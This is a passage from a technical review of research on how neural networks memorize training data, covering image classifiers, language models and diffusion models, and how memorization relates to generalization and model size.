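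Training time is a more plausible limit on how many labels a small classifier memorizes. Larger language models memorized random sequences earlier in training than smaller ones, so a small classifier might also leave more singletons unfitted than a large one when training stops. Feldman also cites experiments in which compressing a trained network increased errors most on atypical examples. This is suggestive evidence about small networks, but compressing a large network differs from training a small one.

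The part of the premise about how larger models fit singletons is less secure. A larger model may represent a rare example as similar to others whose labels predict its own. It could then get more rare cases right than a smaller model while memorizing fewer of them, and Feldman's theorem would still hold for both models.

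## Experiments that test whether memorized examples help

Feldman's theorem can't show how many useful rare examples a real dataset contains. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for them in MNIST (images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), and ImageNet (about 1.28 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

### Estimating the scores

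Computing memorization scores directly would require retraining a network many times without each example, which means millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 models on each of the two smaller datasets and 2,000 on ImageNet, giving each model a random 70% of the training set. About 2,800 of the CIFAR-100 models therefore trained on any given image, and about 1,200 did not. The image's estimated score is the difference in accuracy on it between these two groups. The same models provide estimates for every image, with a standard error of at most about 0.035 on CIFAR-100.

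They also show how much a training image affects a test image. Suppose a test photograph is labeled correctly by 60% of the models whose training data included a particular photograph of a bee, and by 35% of the other models. The training photograph then has an influence of 0.25 on the test photograph.

These scores are probably somewhat higher than they would be with the full training set. If a dataset has two photographs of the same rare kind, a 70% subset that includes one will lack the other about 30% of the time, leaving only one example of that kind in the subset.

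### Removing memorized images

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a score of at least 0.3. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images scored above 0.25. Images with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled, while those near 0 were typical of their class.

When Feldman and Zhang removed the memorized 32% of ImageNet and retrained, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing a random 32% lowered it by about 2.6 points. The random sample contained about a third of the memorized images, so this comparison understates how much more useful memorized images are than typical ones.

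Still, the 3.4-point loss is smaller than the theory's standard example would suggest. With Zipf frequencies and *n* training examples, each singleton that a model gets wrong lowers its accuracy by about 1/(2*n*). If all the memorized ImageNet images were singletons, getting them all wrong would lower accuracy by half of 32%, or 16 points. Removing an image lowers accuracy on it by roughly its memorization score, which was at least 0.3 for these images, so the expected loss from removing them all is between about 5 and 16 points. The smaller loss suggests that many memorized images are outliers that rarely have a match in new data, or that memorizing one photograph only partly helps with others of its kind.

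### Pairs of training and test images

If memorizing a rare example helps a model classify other examples from the same subpopulation, some test images should depend heavily on a single training image. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

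| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

MNIST has few pairs, as the theory predicts for a dataset with little variety and many examples per class. In the other two datasets, almost nine in ten affected test images depended strongly on only one training image.

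The researchers then retrained the CIFAR-100 network 100 times with the training images from these pairs and 100 times without them. Removing the images lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%, a loss of 2.54 points. On the 888 paired test images, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for 2.38 of those points. So these training images helped almost only with the test images they were paired with. If they had mainly taught the network general features, accuracy would have fallen on other test images too.

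The researchers selected these training images for their influence on this particular test set. With a new test set, some of them would have no match, and other memorized images would gain one. The 2.54 points therefore indicate how much accuracy depends on such pairs, not how much these particular images would help on new data. The effect is probably smaller for ImageNet. If accuracy on its 1,462 paired test images also fell by 27 points, overall accuracy would fall by about 0.8 points.

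### Language tasks and cheaper estimates

Data attribution, the study of how individual training examples affect a model's predictions, can require training thousands of models, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. These can miss memorization. Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on random subsets, which cut training time by a factor of 720. Only 38 images then had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The earlier layers had already learned to represent the memorized images as similar to others in their class, so leaving an image out when retraining the last layer made little difference.

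Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, tested the theory on language with a different shortcut, influence functions. These use a trained model's gradients to estimate how its prediction would change if one training example counted slightly less. They ranked training examples by each one's estimated effect on the model's prediction for that same example. They did this with DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on three tasks: judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive, whether one sentence follows from another, and which topic a question belongs to.

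The most memorized film reviews were unusual for their class. In the most memorized tenth of negative reviews, an average of 36% of the phrases were positive, compared with 23% for all negative reviews. One praised a film's "tremendous promise" before condemning its clichés. In the second task, a highly memorized example required the model to treat "iPod" and "mp3 player" as equivalent, a pair that appeared only once in the training data.

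Removing memorized examples reduced accuracy more than removing random ones on all three tasks. On the film reviews, removing the most memorized 30% lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. The test set had only 1,821 sentences, so the difference amounts to about 13 sentences, averaged over five training runs. Still, DistilBERT had already learned from a large body of text, and this pretraining had not removed all the benefit of memorizing examples from the new task.

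### Objections to the removal experiments

Removing examples changes the mix of training data as well as the amount. Random removal controls for the amount, but it keeps most kinds of example, while removing memorized examples can eliminate a rare kind altogether. A drop in overall accuracy could come from losing variety that helps the model learn general features. This explanation largely fails for the CIFAR-100 pairs, because the drop was concentrated on the paired test images. It is more plausible for the language experiments, which measured only overall accuracy.

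Near-duplicates are a more serious problem. Feldman and Zhang found that pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. More than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed visually similar objects from different sets of photographs. But near-duplicates account for a larger share of the accuracy benefit than of the pairs. For example, if a fifth of the pairs had an average influence of 0.7 and the rest averaged 0.25, that fifth would supply about 41% of the total influence. Near-duplicates could therefore explain much of the 2.54-point loss, though probably not all of it. Repeating the experiment without them would give a better estimate of the benefit on new photographs.

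The number of pairs also depends on the thresholds. Feldman and Zhang chose 0.15 for influence because lower values gave less consistent results. At 0.15, two separate estimates, each from 2,000 models, gave 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, with about 82% of each set in common. A stricter threshold would give fewer pairs and a smaller benefit. However, noise in the selection can't explain why accuracy fell when the researchers retrained the network, because pairs selected by chance would not have produced that drop in new training runs.

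Another way to meet the first objection is to suppress memorization without removing any data. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* gave every training image a random label as well as its real one. An extra output layer learned to predict the random label from the network's internal representation of the image. On ImageNet, it got about 70% of the random labels right, even though the rest of the network trained only on the real classes, so the representation must have retained enough detail to tell individual images apart. The researchers then added a penalty that trained the network to make these predictions fail.

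The penalty raised ImageNet test accuracy by up to 1.5 points, to 68.5%, but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 with both architectures tested. It also stopped helping when the researchers trained on small portions of ImageNet, although the network memorized more then. This fits Feldman's account, in which memorizing matters most when the training set has few examples of each kind.

The network that gained test accuracy on the full ImageNet dataset still memorized, but in earlier layers, so the gain doesn't show that the network is better off without memorization. The researchers had applied the penalty only to the last of 12 layers, and the random labels became easier to predict from layers 2 to 6. When they penalized every layer, the random labels became unpredictable throughout the network and the gain disappeared.

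### When memorization preserves a misleading rule

Memorizing exceptions can also stop a model from learning a better rule. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Suppose 90% of the cows in the training photographs stand on grass and 90% of the camels on sand, but in the test photographs the background is unrelated to the animal. If the background is easier to learn, the classifier learns it first and gets the other 10% of the training photographs wrong. It can fix these errors by learning to recognize the animals, or by memorizing incidental details of each photograph.

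Bayat and colleagues prove that a linear classifier trained on photographs without such details comes to rely on the animal and labels new photographs correctly. With enough such details, the classifier memorizes the exceptions, which brings the training loss close to zero before it has learned to use the animal. It then labels new photographs by their background and gets half of them wrong.

The researchers also tested real datasets. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A normally trained network had higher estimated memorization scores for birds on the unusual background. They then trained a network to put more weight on examples that a model gets wrong when it hasn't trained on them. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 72.6% to 88.1%, and memorization scores fell. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity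 photographs, accuracy on the worst group rose from 47.2% to 90.5%.

However, average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 90.4% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 92.4% on CelebA. The new training method also changed which features the network learned, so the network may have memorized less because it learned to recognize the birds, rather than the other way around. The theorem is better evidence that memorization can do harm, but it applies only to a simple classifier.

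This result is compatible with Feldman's theorem, which assumes that training and test data come from the same source. The exceptions differ from true singletons, because a rule learned from the other photographs would cover them. If larger models stored more exceptions like these, that would weaken the simplicity claim, but the theorem does not address model size.

Whether memorization does harm also depends on how the model stores the exceptions. In a simple regression task, Bayat and colleagues trained models to fit noisy points exactly and varied the strength of the incidental details in the input. With weak details, the model learned the true curve and used the details to fit the noise at each training point, so its predictions elsewhere stayed accurate. With stronger details, it relied on them too much and learned only part of the curve. With none, it had to bend the curve to pass through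 every noisy point, and it predicted new data poorly.

### When a memorized item helps in new combinations

A memorized example can be useful beyond its own subpopulation if the model can combine it with what it learned from other examples. Suppose a model predicts a total by adding the values of an example's features, and has learned from many examples that two common features are worth 2 and 3. One training example has both of these features and a rare one, and its total is 9. To fit it, the model must give the rare feature a value of 4. If the model learns from another example that a second rare feature is worth 6, it can predict 10 for the two rare features together, even though that combination was not in the training data.

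*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* proves a version of this for linear models. When the data have no noise and rare features seldom occur together, the model learns the exact values of most of the rare features it has seen, including many that appeared only once. With noise, the error for a feature seen once is about as large as the noise.

The researchers also trained neural networks to add three digits shown as separate images. Some digits were represented by ten unfamiliar handwritten characters, each of which appeared in exactly one training example. Each test example contained two of these characters. Networks that processed the three images separately and memorized the training data had test losses between 0.14 and 0.18. Strong weight decay prevented full memorization and raised their losses to between 0.64 and 2.87. A network that mixed the images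 from the first layer had a loss of about 23 with or without weight decay, so memorization helped only when the network could combine what it had stored.

The test reused the character images from the training set, so it shows that a network can use a stored item in a new combination, but not that it would recognize a new drawing of the character. Strong weight decay can also impair a network in ways unrelated to memorization. Still, the networks that succeeded combined a general rule for addition with the stored value of each character, so memorizing the characters did not stop them from learning the rule.

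### Usefulness and necessity

The image experiments show that memorized examples help the networks that memorize them, and the language experiments suggest the same. The claim that memorization is necessary is stronger, because it means that no algorithm could reach the same accuracy from the same data while memorizing less. Removing a photograph from the training data can't test this claim, because then no algorithm can learn from it. A direct test would keep all the data, reduce the memorization scores, and check whether accuracy stayed the same.

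Neither of the two attempts closest to this test is a clear counterexample to the claim that memorization is necessary. The modified training on Waterbirds lowered both memorization scores and average accuracy, and the ImageNet penalty raised accuracy but shifted memorization to earlier layers. The claim therefore still depends on Feldman's theorem. The paired images are evidence that the theorem's main condition, a tail of rare but useful examples, holds to some extent in CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

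Whether memorization is necessary also depends on what counts as memorization. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities* (2026) discusses results on how much information a learned model reveals about its training data. In some learning problems, a standard learner has to reveal a lot, but randomly compressing the finished model can remove that requirement. These results don't contradict the theorem about labels, because a compressed model could reveal much less about its training data and still have to get the same rare examples right.

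## Why larger image classifiers can memorize less on average

Feldman and Zhang scored each dataset with a single network design, so their results don't show whether a larger network would have memorized more. Lukasik and colleagues computed the same score for networks of a range of sizes. They trained ResNets, a family of image networks, with 8 to 110 layers on CIFAR-100 and its ten-class counterpart CIFAR-10, and with 18 to 152 layers on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They also trained MobileNets, compact networks designed for phones, at 0.35 to 1.25 times the standard scale on Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet.

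The memorization scores come from Feldman and Zhang's method of training on random 70% subsets, but with only 400 copies of each network per dataset. A single image's score can therefore easily be off by 0.05, although the average over a whole dataset is much more precise.

### The two terms of the score

On CIFAR-100, the average score rose up to 20 layers and then fell slightly. On ImageNet, it kept rising with size.

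The memorization score is a network's accuracy on an image when it trained on that image minus its accuracy when the image was left out, and larger networks tend to do better on both. Suppose a small network gets 60% of its training images right and 45% of unseen ones, for an average score of 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. A medium network scores 1.00 − 0.60 = 0.40, and a large one 1.00 − 0.70 = 0.30. From small to medium, the score goes up because accuracy rises faster on training images than on unseen ones. From medium to large, training accuracy is already 100%, so any improvement on unseen images lowers the score. The ImageNet networks had not reached perfect training accuracy, which is why their average score was still going up.

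The accuracies that Lukasik and colleagues list for CIFAR-100 follow the same course:

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 66% | 57% | 9 points |
| ResNet-14 | 82% | 65% | 17 |
| ResNet-20 | 90% | 67% | 23 |
| ResNet-32 | 98% | 69% | 29 |
| ResNet-44 | 100% | 71% | 29 |
| ResNet-56 | 100% | 71% | 29 |
| ResNet-110 | 100% | 73% | 27 |

The average score should nearly equal the difference in the last column, but the difference peaks at 32 to 56 layers and the score peaks at 20. This mismatch makes sense if the accuracies come from networks trained on all the images, because the networks used to compute the scores were trained on only 70% of them and could fit that smaller set at a smaller size. The later fall is small, at about 2 points.

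The rise is much larger. Between 8 and 44 layers, training accuracy went up by 34 points and test accuracy by 14, so about 20 points of the training gain came from images the network got right only because it had trained on them. Feldman's theorem is relevant to model size only if larger models memorize rare examples that smaller ones miss. The ResNets did memorize many more examples over this range, but the table can't show how many were rare or whether memorizing them raised test accuracy.

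The fall in average memorization after networks reach perfect training accuracy is weak evidence for the simplicity claim. It follows arithmetically from larger networks doing better on unseen images, so it provides no further evidence.

In a synthetic example, Lukasik and colleagues arranged one class of points in a circle and the other in a wider circle around it, with a few outliers of the second class in the middle. They left out one outlier and trained networks on the rest of the points. A network with one hidden layer of 10,000 units (about 50,000 parameters) drew separate boundaries around the remaining outliers. A network with four hidden layers of 500 units (about 750,000 parameters) drew one connected region around them, so it classified the missing outlier correctly more often. One region is arguably a simpler hypothesis than several, so the example fits the simplicity claim. But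 the researchers built it to illustrate an intuition, and the larger network was also deeper, so the difference could come from depth rather than size.

### Images that larger networks memorize more

Some images' scores rose while others fell, which the average hides. As networks grew, more images had scores near 0 and more had scores near 1, so the distribution split more clearly into two peaks. Lukasik and colleagues saw this on all four datasets, and also when they made a ResNet wider instead of deeper.

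They sorted the CIFAR-100 images by how their scores changed with depth, treating any change below a threshold as no change:

| Score as depth increases | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 24.3% | 39.5% |
| Rising | 17.5% | 29.8% |
| Falling | 14.5% | 10.5% |
| Rising, then falling | 31.6% | 18.7% |
| Other | 12.1% | 1.6% |

In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, Lukasik and colleagues write that most samples were memorized less under larger models. These counts don't support that. Images whose scores fall, combined with those whose scores rise and then fall, make up 46% at the lower threshold and 29% at the higher one. At the higher threshold, images with rising scores outnumber those with falling scores almost three to one. Both thresholds lead to the same conclusion, but I would trust the higher one more because the lower one, 0.05, is about the size of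 the error in a single score.

Images whose scores stay constant as models grow are mostly easy ones with low scores at every size. Those whose scores fall, or rise and then fall, tend to be hard but correctly labelled. Among networks not trained on one photograph of a plain, ResNet-20 networks answered "plain" 22% of the time and "caterpillar" 39% of the time, while ResNet-110 networks answered "plain" 86% of the time. The deeper networks could work out the label from other photographs, so labelling this one correctly depended less on memorizing it.

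Images whose memorization scores rise with model size are often ambiguous or mislabelled. One is labelled "willow tree" but could equally be a forest. Without training on it, ResNet-20 networks answered "willow tree" 74% of the time, while ResNet-110 networks did so only 20% of the time and mostly answered "forest". Both sizes fit the label when they train on the photograph, so its score rises from about 0.26 for ResNet-20 to 0.80 for ResNet-110. Lukasik and colleagues suggest that when a photograph has two defensible labels, small networks favour the easier one and large networks shift towards the harder one. The score would then rise with model size if the annotator chose the easier label and fall if the annotator chose the harder one.

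A score can also rise because small networks never fit the label. Networks with 20 and 110 layers mostly classified one photograph labelled "sunflower" as a television unless they had trained on it. Accuracy on an image like this is close to zero for networks that haven't trained on it, so its score rises as soon as a network is large enough to fit the label. Rare but correctly labelled images can behave the same way, and the counts above don't separate them from mislabelled ones.

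Neither kind of rise is strong evidence against the simplicity claim. In both cases, what the network learned from the other photographs points to a different label, and any hypothesis that fits the given label needs an exception. A better rule might have covered some of the correctly labelled images, but we can't identify them from the scores.

Lukasik and colleagues also tried two measures that take less computation than the memorization score: the average probability that a network gives the correct label over the course of training, and the layer at which its prediction stops changing. Both correlate with the memorization score, but neither has two peaks, so a researcher who used them instead would have missed the images that larger networks memorize more.

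### Distillation

In distillation, a small student network learns to match the probabilities that a teacher network assigns to each class, instead of learning from the labels alone. Lukasik and colleagues trained both networks on the same 70% of the images, so any image left out of the teacher's training was also new to the student.

Distilling a ResNet-32 from a ResNet-110 teacher lowered its training accuracy from 98% to 95% and raised its test accuracy from 69% to 73%, narrowing the gap from 29 points to 22. Of the images that the distilled network memorized less than an ordinary ResNet-32 did, 97% were ones whose memorization scores rise with network size, though these make up only 17.5% of the dataset. Distillation therefore reduces memorization of the ambiguous and mislabelled images that larger networks memorize more.

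Lukasik and colleagues propose that this frees the student to do better on easier examples. Another plausible reason is that the teacher gives "forest" some probability on the willow photograph, so training pushes the student less strongly toward the doubtful label. A ResNet-32 taught by another ResNet-32 also memorized less, so the teacher doesn't have to be larger. Accuracy didn't improve for every student, since ResNet-14 and ResNet-20 students of the ResNet-110 teacher did worse on the test set than networks trained normally.

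The ResNet-32 result shows that a network can memorize less and become more accurate with the same data. It doesn't refute Feldman's theorem, because a photograph whose label conflicts with many similar photographs is not rare in his sense.

### Fitting random labels as the dataset grows

The average score can start to fall only when networks fit nearly all their training images, and the network size this requires depends on the dataset. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, measured this dependence with small convolutional networks, which scan an image with learned filters. They trained networks of eight widths on 3,125 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images for up to 100 passes. Some runs used the true labels, others used random labels, and others replaced the images with random pixels.

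With random labels, the width needed to fit the data grew roughly as the number of images to the power 0.4. Sixteen times as many images required a network about three times as wide, which has about nine times as many parameters because the parameter count grows roughly with the square of the width. If the number of labels a network can store were strictly proportional to its number of parameters, the exponent would be 0.5. With true labels the exponent was lower, at 0.2 to 0.4 when the batch size and learning rate stayed fixed, and with random pixels it was 0.5 to 0.7. ImageNet has about 25 times as many images as CIFAR-100, which helps explain why the ImageNet networks had not reached perfect training accuracy.

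Training took fewer passes on larger datasets, even with random labels, which have nothing in common. For one wide network, Attri and Guth summarize the number of passes needed to reach 95% training accuracy as *a* + *b*/*n*, where *n* is the number of images. With random labels, *a* was 34.7 and *b* about 75,000, which gives 59 passes for 3,125 images and 36 for 50,000. Total training still grew, because a pass over 50,000 images is 16 times as long as a pass over 3,125.

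Song and Ye found the opposite for arithmetic problems, where the number of passes rose steeply as the data filled a model's capacity. The two results are compatible if the image network was far from full. Fifty thousand random choices among ten labels contain about 166,000 bits, and this network has millions of parameters. The faster learning resembles the improvement with practice that Nguyen and colleagues saw in language models, but Attri and Guth did not identify its cause. They ran each configuration only once. With random pixels, the advantage disappeared on larger datasets when they increased the batch size and learning rate along with the data.

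They also trained 20 networks from different starting values on the same random labels. These networks agreed on the training images but gave confident, conflicting answers on new ones, so they had not learned a common rule. Networks trained on true labels mostly agreed on both the training images and new ones.

### Image encoders trained without labels

Self-supervised learning trains a network, called an encoder, on images without labels. The encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, that is useful for later tasks such as classification. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues adapted Feldman's score to encoders in *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024). They made altered versions of a photograph, for example by cropping it, and measured how far apart their representations were. The score is the average distance in encoders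 that never trained on the photograph minus the average distance in encoders that did, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

Average memorization scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.36 across four datasets and several training methods, and atypical images scored highest. Removing the 20,000 most memorized images from ImageNet pretraining lowered later classification accuracy from 69.9% to 66.5%, while removing 20,000 random images lowered it to 67.6%. The memorized images also helped on tasks that used other datasets.

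In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report that encoders with more parameters memorize more, unlike the large ResNets on CIFAR-100. The difference may come from how memorization is scored. A classifier's accuracy on its training images cannot exceed 100%, but an encoder can keep drawing the versions of a training photograph closer together. In one experiment, memorization kept increasing long after training loss and accuracy had levelled off. Memorization is therefore less likely to fall with size in encoders than in classifiers.

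Different measures of memorization give conflicting results here too. *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023) introduced a test for déjà vu, which is when an encoder links a patch of background to the object that appeared with it in a training photograph. Wang and colleagues compared this test with a memorization score and found that encoders trained to fill in hidden parts of an image had the highest rate of déjà vu but the lowest memorization score.

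### The same score in language models

Word-for-word recall rises with size in language models, by 19 percentage points per tenfold increase in the main sample of Carlini and colleagues. The average memorization score of CIFAR-100 classifiers eventually falls as they grow. These results don't conflict, because recall and the memorization score are different measures. Lesci and colleagues point out that using a recall test means measuring only the first term of the score and assuming that the second is zero, that is, that the model could not have produced the passage without training on it. This is reasonable for a long, unusual passage but not for a short or predictable one. Duplicates widen the difference between recall and the score, because their scores stay near zero however well a model recalls them.

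The models are also at different stages of fitting their data. Large language models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times and are far from predicting all of it, which makes them more like the ImageNet networks. Suppose a small model reproduces 10% of the passages it trained on and 1% of those it did not, and a larger one reproduces 30% and 3%. Recall and the average score both rise, the score from 0.09 to 0.27. They would move in opposite directions only if recall of training passages had nearly stopped rising while the model completed more and more passages it had not trained on.

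The available measurements fit this picture. Lesci and colleagues, who subtract an estimate of the second term, found no lasting memorization in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and more in larger ones. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a controlled experiment. It inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, with each text randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The texts with zero copies show how well a model does without training on them. At the same number of copies, the larger model memorized more, and its memorization was detectable with fewer copies. Both models memorized less when the same insertions were spread through 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion.

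These experiments average over groups of texts, so they can't show whether some passages become less memorized while others become more memorized. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) scored individual texts. According to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), this required training 400 models, and unconventional text such as tables, passages in capitals and multilingual text scored highest. But the models were far smaller than modern ones, and the experiment didn't compare model sizes.

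A language experiment to match the one on CIFAR-100 would need hundreds of models at each of several sizes, trained on random subsets of the same text. To leave out a passage, researchers would have to remove every copy of it. They would record both terms of the score for each passage and continue training until the larger models predicted nearly every training token, since average memorization can't be expected to start falling before then.

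Random insertion would reduce the computation needed to measure the average, because a single model at each size can be tested on thousands of included and excluded texts. Measuring how memorization of individual passages changes with model size would still take many models. Training 400 models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each takes about 5 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly twice as many as training the largest Pythia model took. Fifty passes over the data would take 50 times as many operations as one pass.

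## When image generators reproduce their training images

Unlike classifiers, image generators output images, some of which are near-copies of training images. Most research on this copying concerns diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise.

### Why a perfect fit would only copy

In training, a diffusion model receives an image mixed with random noise and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared error of the prediction. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step.

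A noisy image could have come from any of the training images, so the prediction with the lowest expected loss corresponds to a weighted average of all of them. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives the weights. A training image at distance *d* from the noisy image has a weight proportional to *e* to the power −*d*²/(2σ²), where σ is the noise level. Suppose the training set has two one-pixel images, one black (0) and one white (1), and the noisy pixel is 0.4. If σ is 1, the best guess is 0.475, a grey between the two. If σ is 0.1, the best guess is 0.00005, which is practically black. As the noise shrinks toward zero, the average approaches the nearest training image, so a model that fitted its objective perfectly could generate only training images.

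A classifier can fit every training label and still label new photographs correctly. Marion and Wu (2026) point out in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a diffusion model, by contrast, cannot generate anything new at its lowest possible loss. Diffusion models do produce new images in practice, so something must keep them from reaching that loss.

### Detecting copies

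Generated copies are rarely identical to the original pixel for pixel, so researchers need a rule for how close a match has to be. A fixed distance threshold works poorly on small images. When *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) tried a strict one, nearly all the matches were blue skies and green landscapes, which resemble many training images.

Gu and colleagues count a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. For example, distances of 2 and 10 indicate a copy, but distances of 2 and 3 do not. This test can miss copies of duplicated training images, because the duplicates are equally near the generated image.

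In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues use a broader definition, under which an image replicates training data if it contains an object or background that appears identically in a training image, apart from minor changes such as cropping. They score pairs of images with a network trained to detect copies and look for replication among pairs that score above 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match.

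### Early evidence from large models

Somepalli and colleagues found clear copying in models trained on 300 or 3,000 photographs of faces, but a model trained on the full collection produced only similar images. They then generated 1,000 images in each of 100 classes with an existing model trained on ImageNet, and found no significant copying. Stable Diffusion, a larger model trained on over 2 billion captioned images, did copy some of its training images. Of 9,000 images it generated, about 170 (1.88%) scored above 0.5 for similarity to a training image, and many of these reproduced an object or background. The researchers compared the generated images with only 12 million of the training images, so they probably missed other copies.

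Stable Diffusion differed from the ImageNet model in its data as well as its size, so its greater copying may not be due to size alone. Training images that it closely matched had an average of 34.1 copies in the part of the data searched, compared with 11.6 for a random image. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), Somepalli, Singla and colleagues tested a later version of Stable Diffusion, whose developers had removed duplicates from its training data. About 1.2% of the images it generated from 100,000 real user prompts were still possible copies. Captions also affected copying when the researchers fine-tuned the model on smaller datasets. It copied least when every image had the same caption, and they suggest that a specific caption works like a key to a particular image.

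Gu and colleagues found an even stronger effect when they attached random labels to the training images. Their standard model produced no detectable copies after training on all 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, but with random labels, more than 65% of the model's output was copies.

Nasr and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion, which has 890 million parameters, with Imagen, which has 2 billion. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data, generated 500 images from each, and found copies of 109 training images. For Imagen, they tried only the 1,000 most duplicated captions and found 23 copies. Imagen's rate is much higher, 2.3% against 0.03%, but its captions came from the very top of the duplication ranking. If 23 of Stable Diffusion's 109 copies came from its own top 1,000, the two models would have the same rate on their 1,000 most duplicated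 captions.

A test on unusual images avoids this problem. Nasr and colleagues ranked each training image by its distance from its 1,000 nearest neighbours. Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 most isolated images, none of which had duplicates, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most isolated. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to Imagen's size, but Imagen also trained for longer and on a smaller dataset, and both increase copying.

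### The largest dataset a model can copy

To isolate the effect of model size, researchers have to train models that are otherwise identical. Gu and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, looking for the largest training set at which a model still copied training images in at least 90% of its output. Their standard model reached 90% with 1,000 training images but copied far less with 5,000, even after 40,000 passes over the data.

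Widening the network to 219 million parameters raised the limit from about 1,000 images to about 5,000. Deepening it raised the limit only at first. The deepest network had 138 million parameters, but its limit was between 1,000 and 2,000 images, lower than that of a network half as deep. Parameter count alone therefore does not determine how much a diffusion model copies.

These models probably had enough storage capacity. An uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes 24,576 bits, so 5,000 of them take 123 million bits, or about 0.56 bits per parameter in the widest model. Language models can store several times as much per parameter. The two kinds of network differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that training time limited the copying more than capacity did.

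### When copying begins

Several studies have measured the memorization onset time, the number of updates after which a model starts to memorize its training images. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained models with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters on up to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. The time the models took to begin generating good images did not depend on the size of the dataset. They began to copy training images much later, after a time proportional to the number of those images. Both times were inversely proportional to the network's width, so doubling the width, which roughly quadruples the number of parameters, halved both.

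With 4 million parameters, good images took about 94,000 updates, and copying began after about 300 updates per training image. These figures give the following estimates:

| Training images | Parameters | Good images after | Copying begins after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 million | 94,000 updates | 300,000 updates |
| 10,000 | 4 million | 94,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 16 million | 47,000 | 1.5 million |
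| 30,000 | 16 million | 47,000 | 4.5 million |

Suppose a developer has 10,000 images and can train for 2 million updates. The smaller model finishes training before copying begins. The larger one starts to copy after 1.5 million updates, but the developer can avoid this by stopping between 47,000 and 1.5 million updates, or by collecting 20,000 more images. With only about 300 images, copying begins as soon as the output is good, whatever the model's width, so stopping early can't help. These update counts would not carry over to most practical models, which train with a faster optimizer, and three model sizes are too few to establish the exact relation to size.

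In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) found the same dependence on dataset size in a much larger model, with about 500 million parameters. They trained it on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and took memorization to begin when the loss on held-out images stopped following the training loss. With the largest dataset, the model had about 30,000 parameters per training image, yet when they stopped training at that point, it produced good-quality images and they found no copies among them. By the end of training, models trained on the smaller datasets produced only copies. Diffusion models that generate text showed the same dependence on dataset size. These results contradict the view of some earlier researchers that a diffusion model can generalize only if it is too small to memorize its training set.

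In another experiment, Favero and colleagues trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 faces and had both generate images from the same random noise. Before the onset, the two models produced nearly identical images. The sets shared no images, so the models must have learned patterns common to both sets. After the onset, their outputs diverged, and each model's images came to resemble its own training set. So even models with plenty of room to store individual images can learn the shared pattern first, as the simplicity claim suggests.

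This order depends on having enough data. Favero and colleagues also trained models on strings of symbols from an artificial grammar, a short set of rules that generates every valid string. A model trained on 16,384 strings learned the rules and produced valid new strings before it began to copy, while one trained on 256 produced valid strings only by copying. The rules were just as short in both cases, but 256 strings were too few for the model to find them. The experiment used one network size, so it can't show whether a larger network would be more likely to copy.

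Marion and Wu tested the widest range of sizes, from 3 million to 201 million parameters. Larger models began to memorize sooner and generated better images before that point. A larger dataset also improved the best images, but delayed memorization. The experiment used only CIFAR-10, so the size of either effect could differ on other datasets. The results also show that good image quality is no evidence of originality. The usual quality measures compare generated images as a group with real ones, and they gave nearly the same result whether the real ones were training or test images, even after the model had started copying.

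### Why more images delay copying

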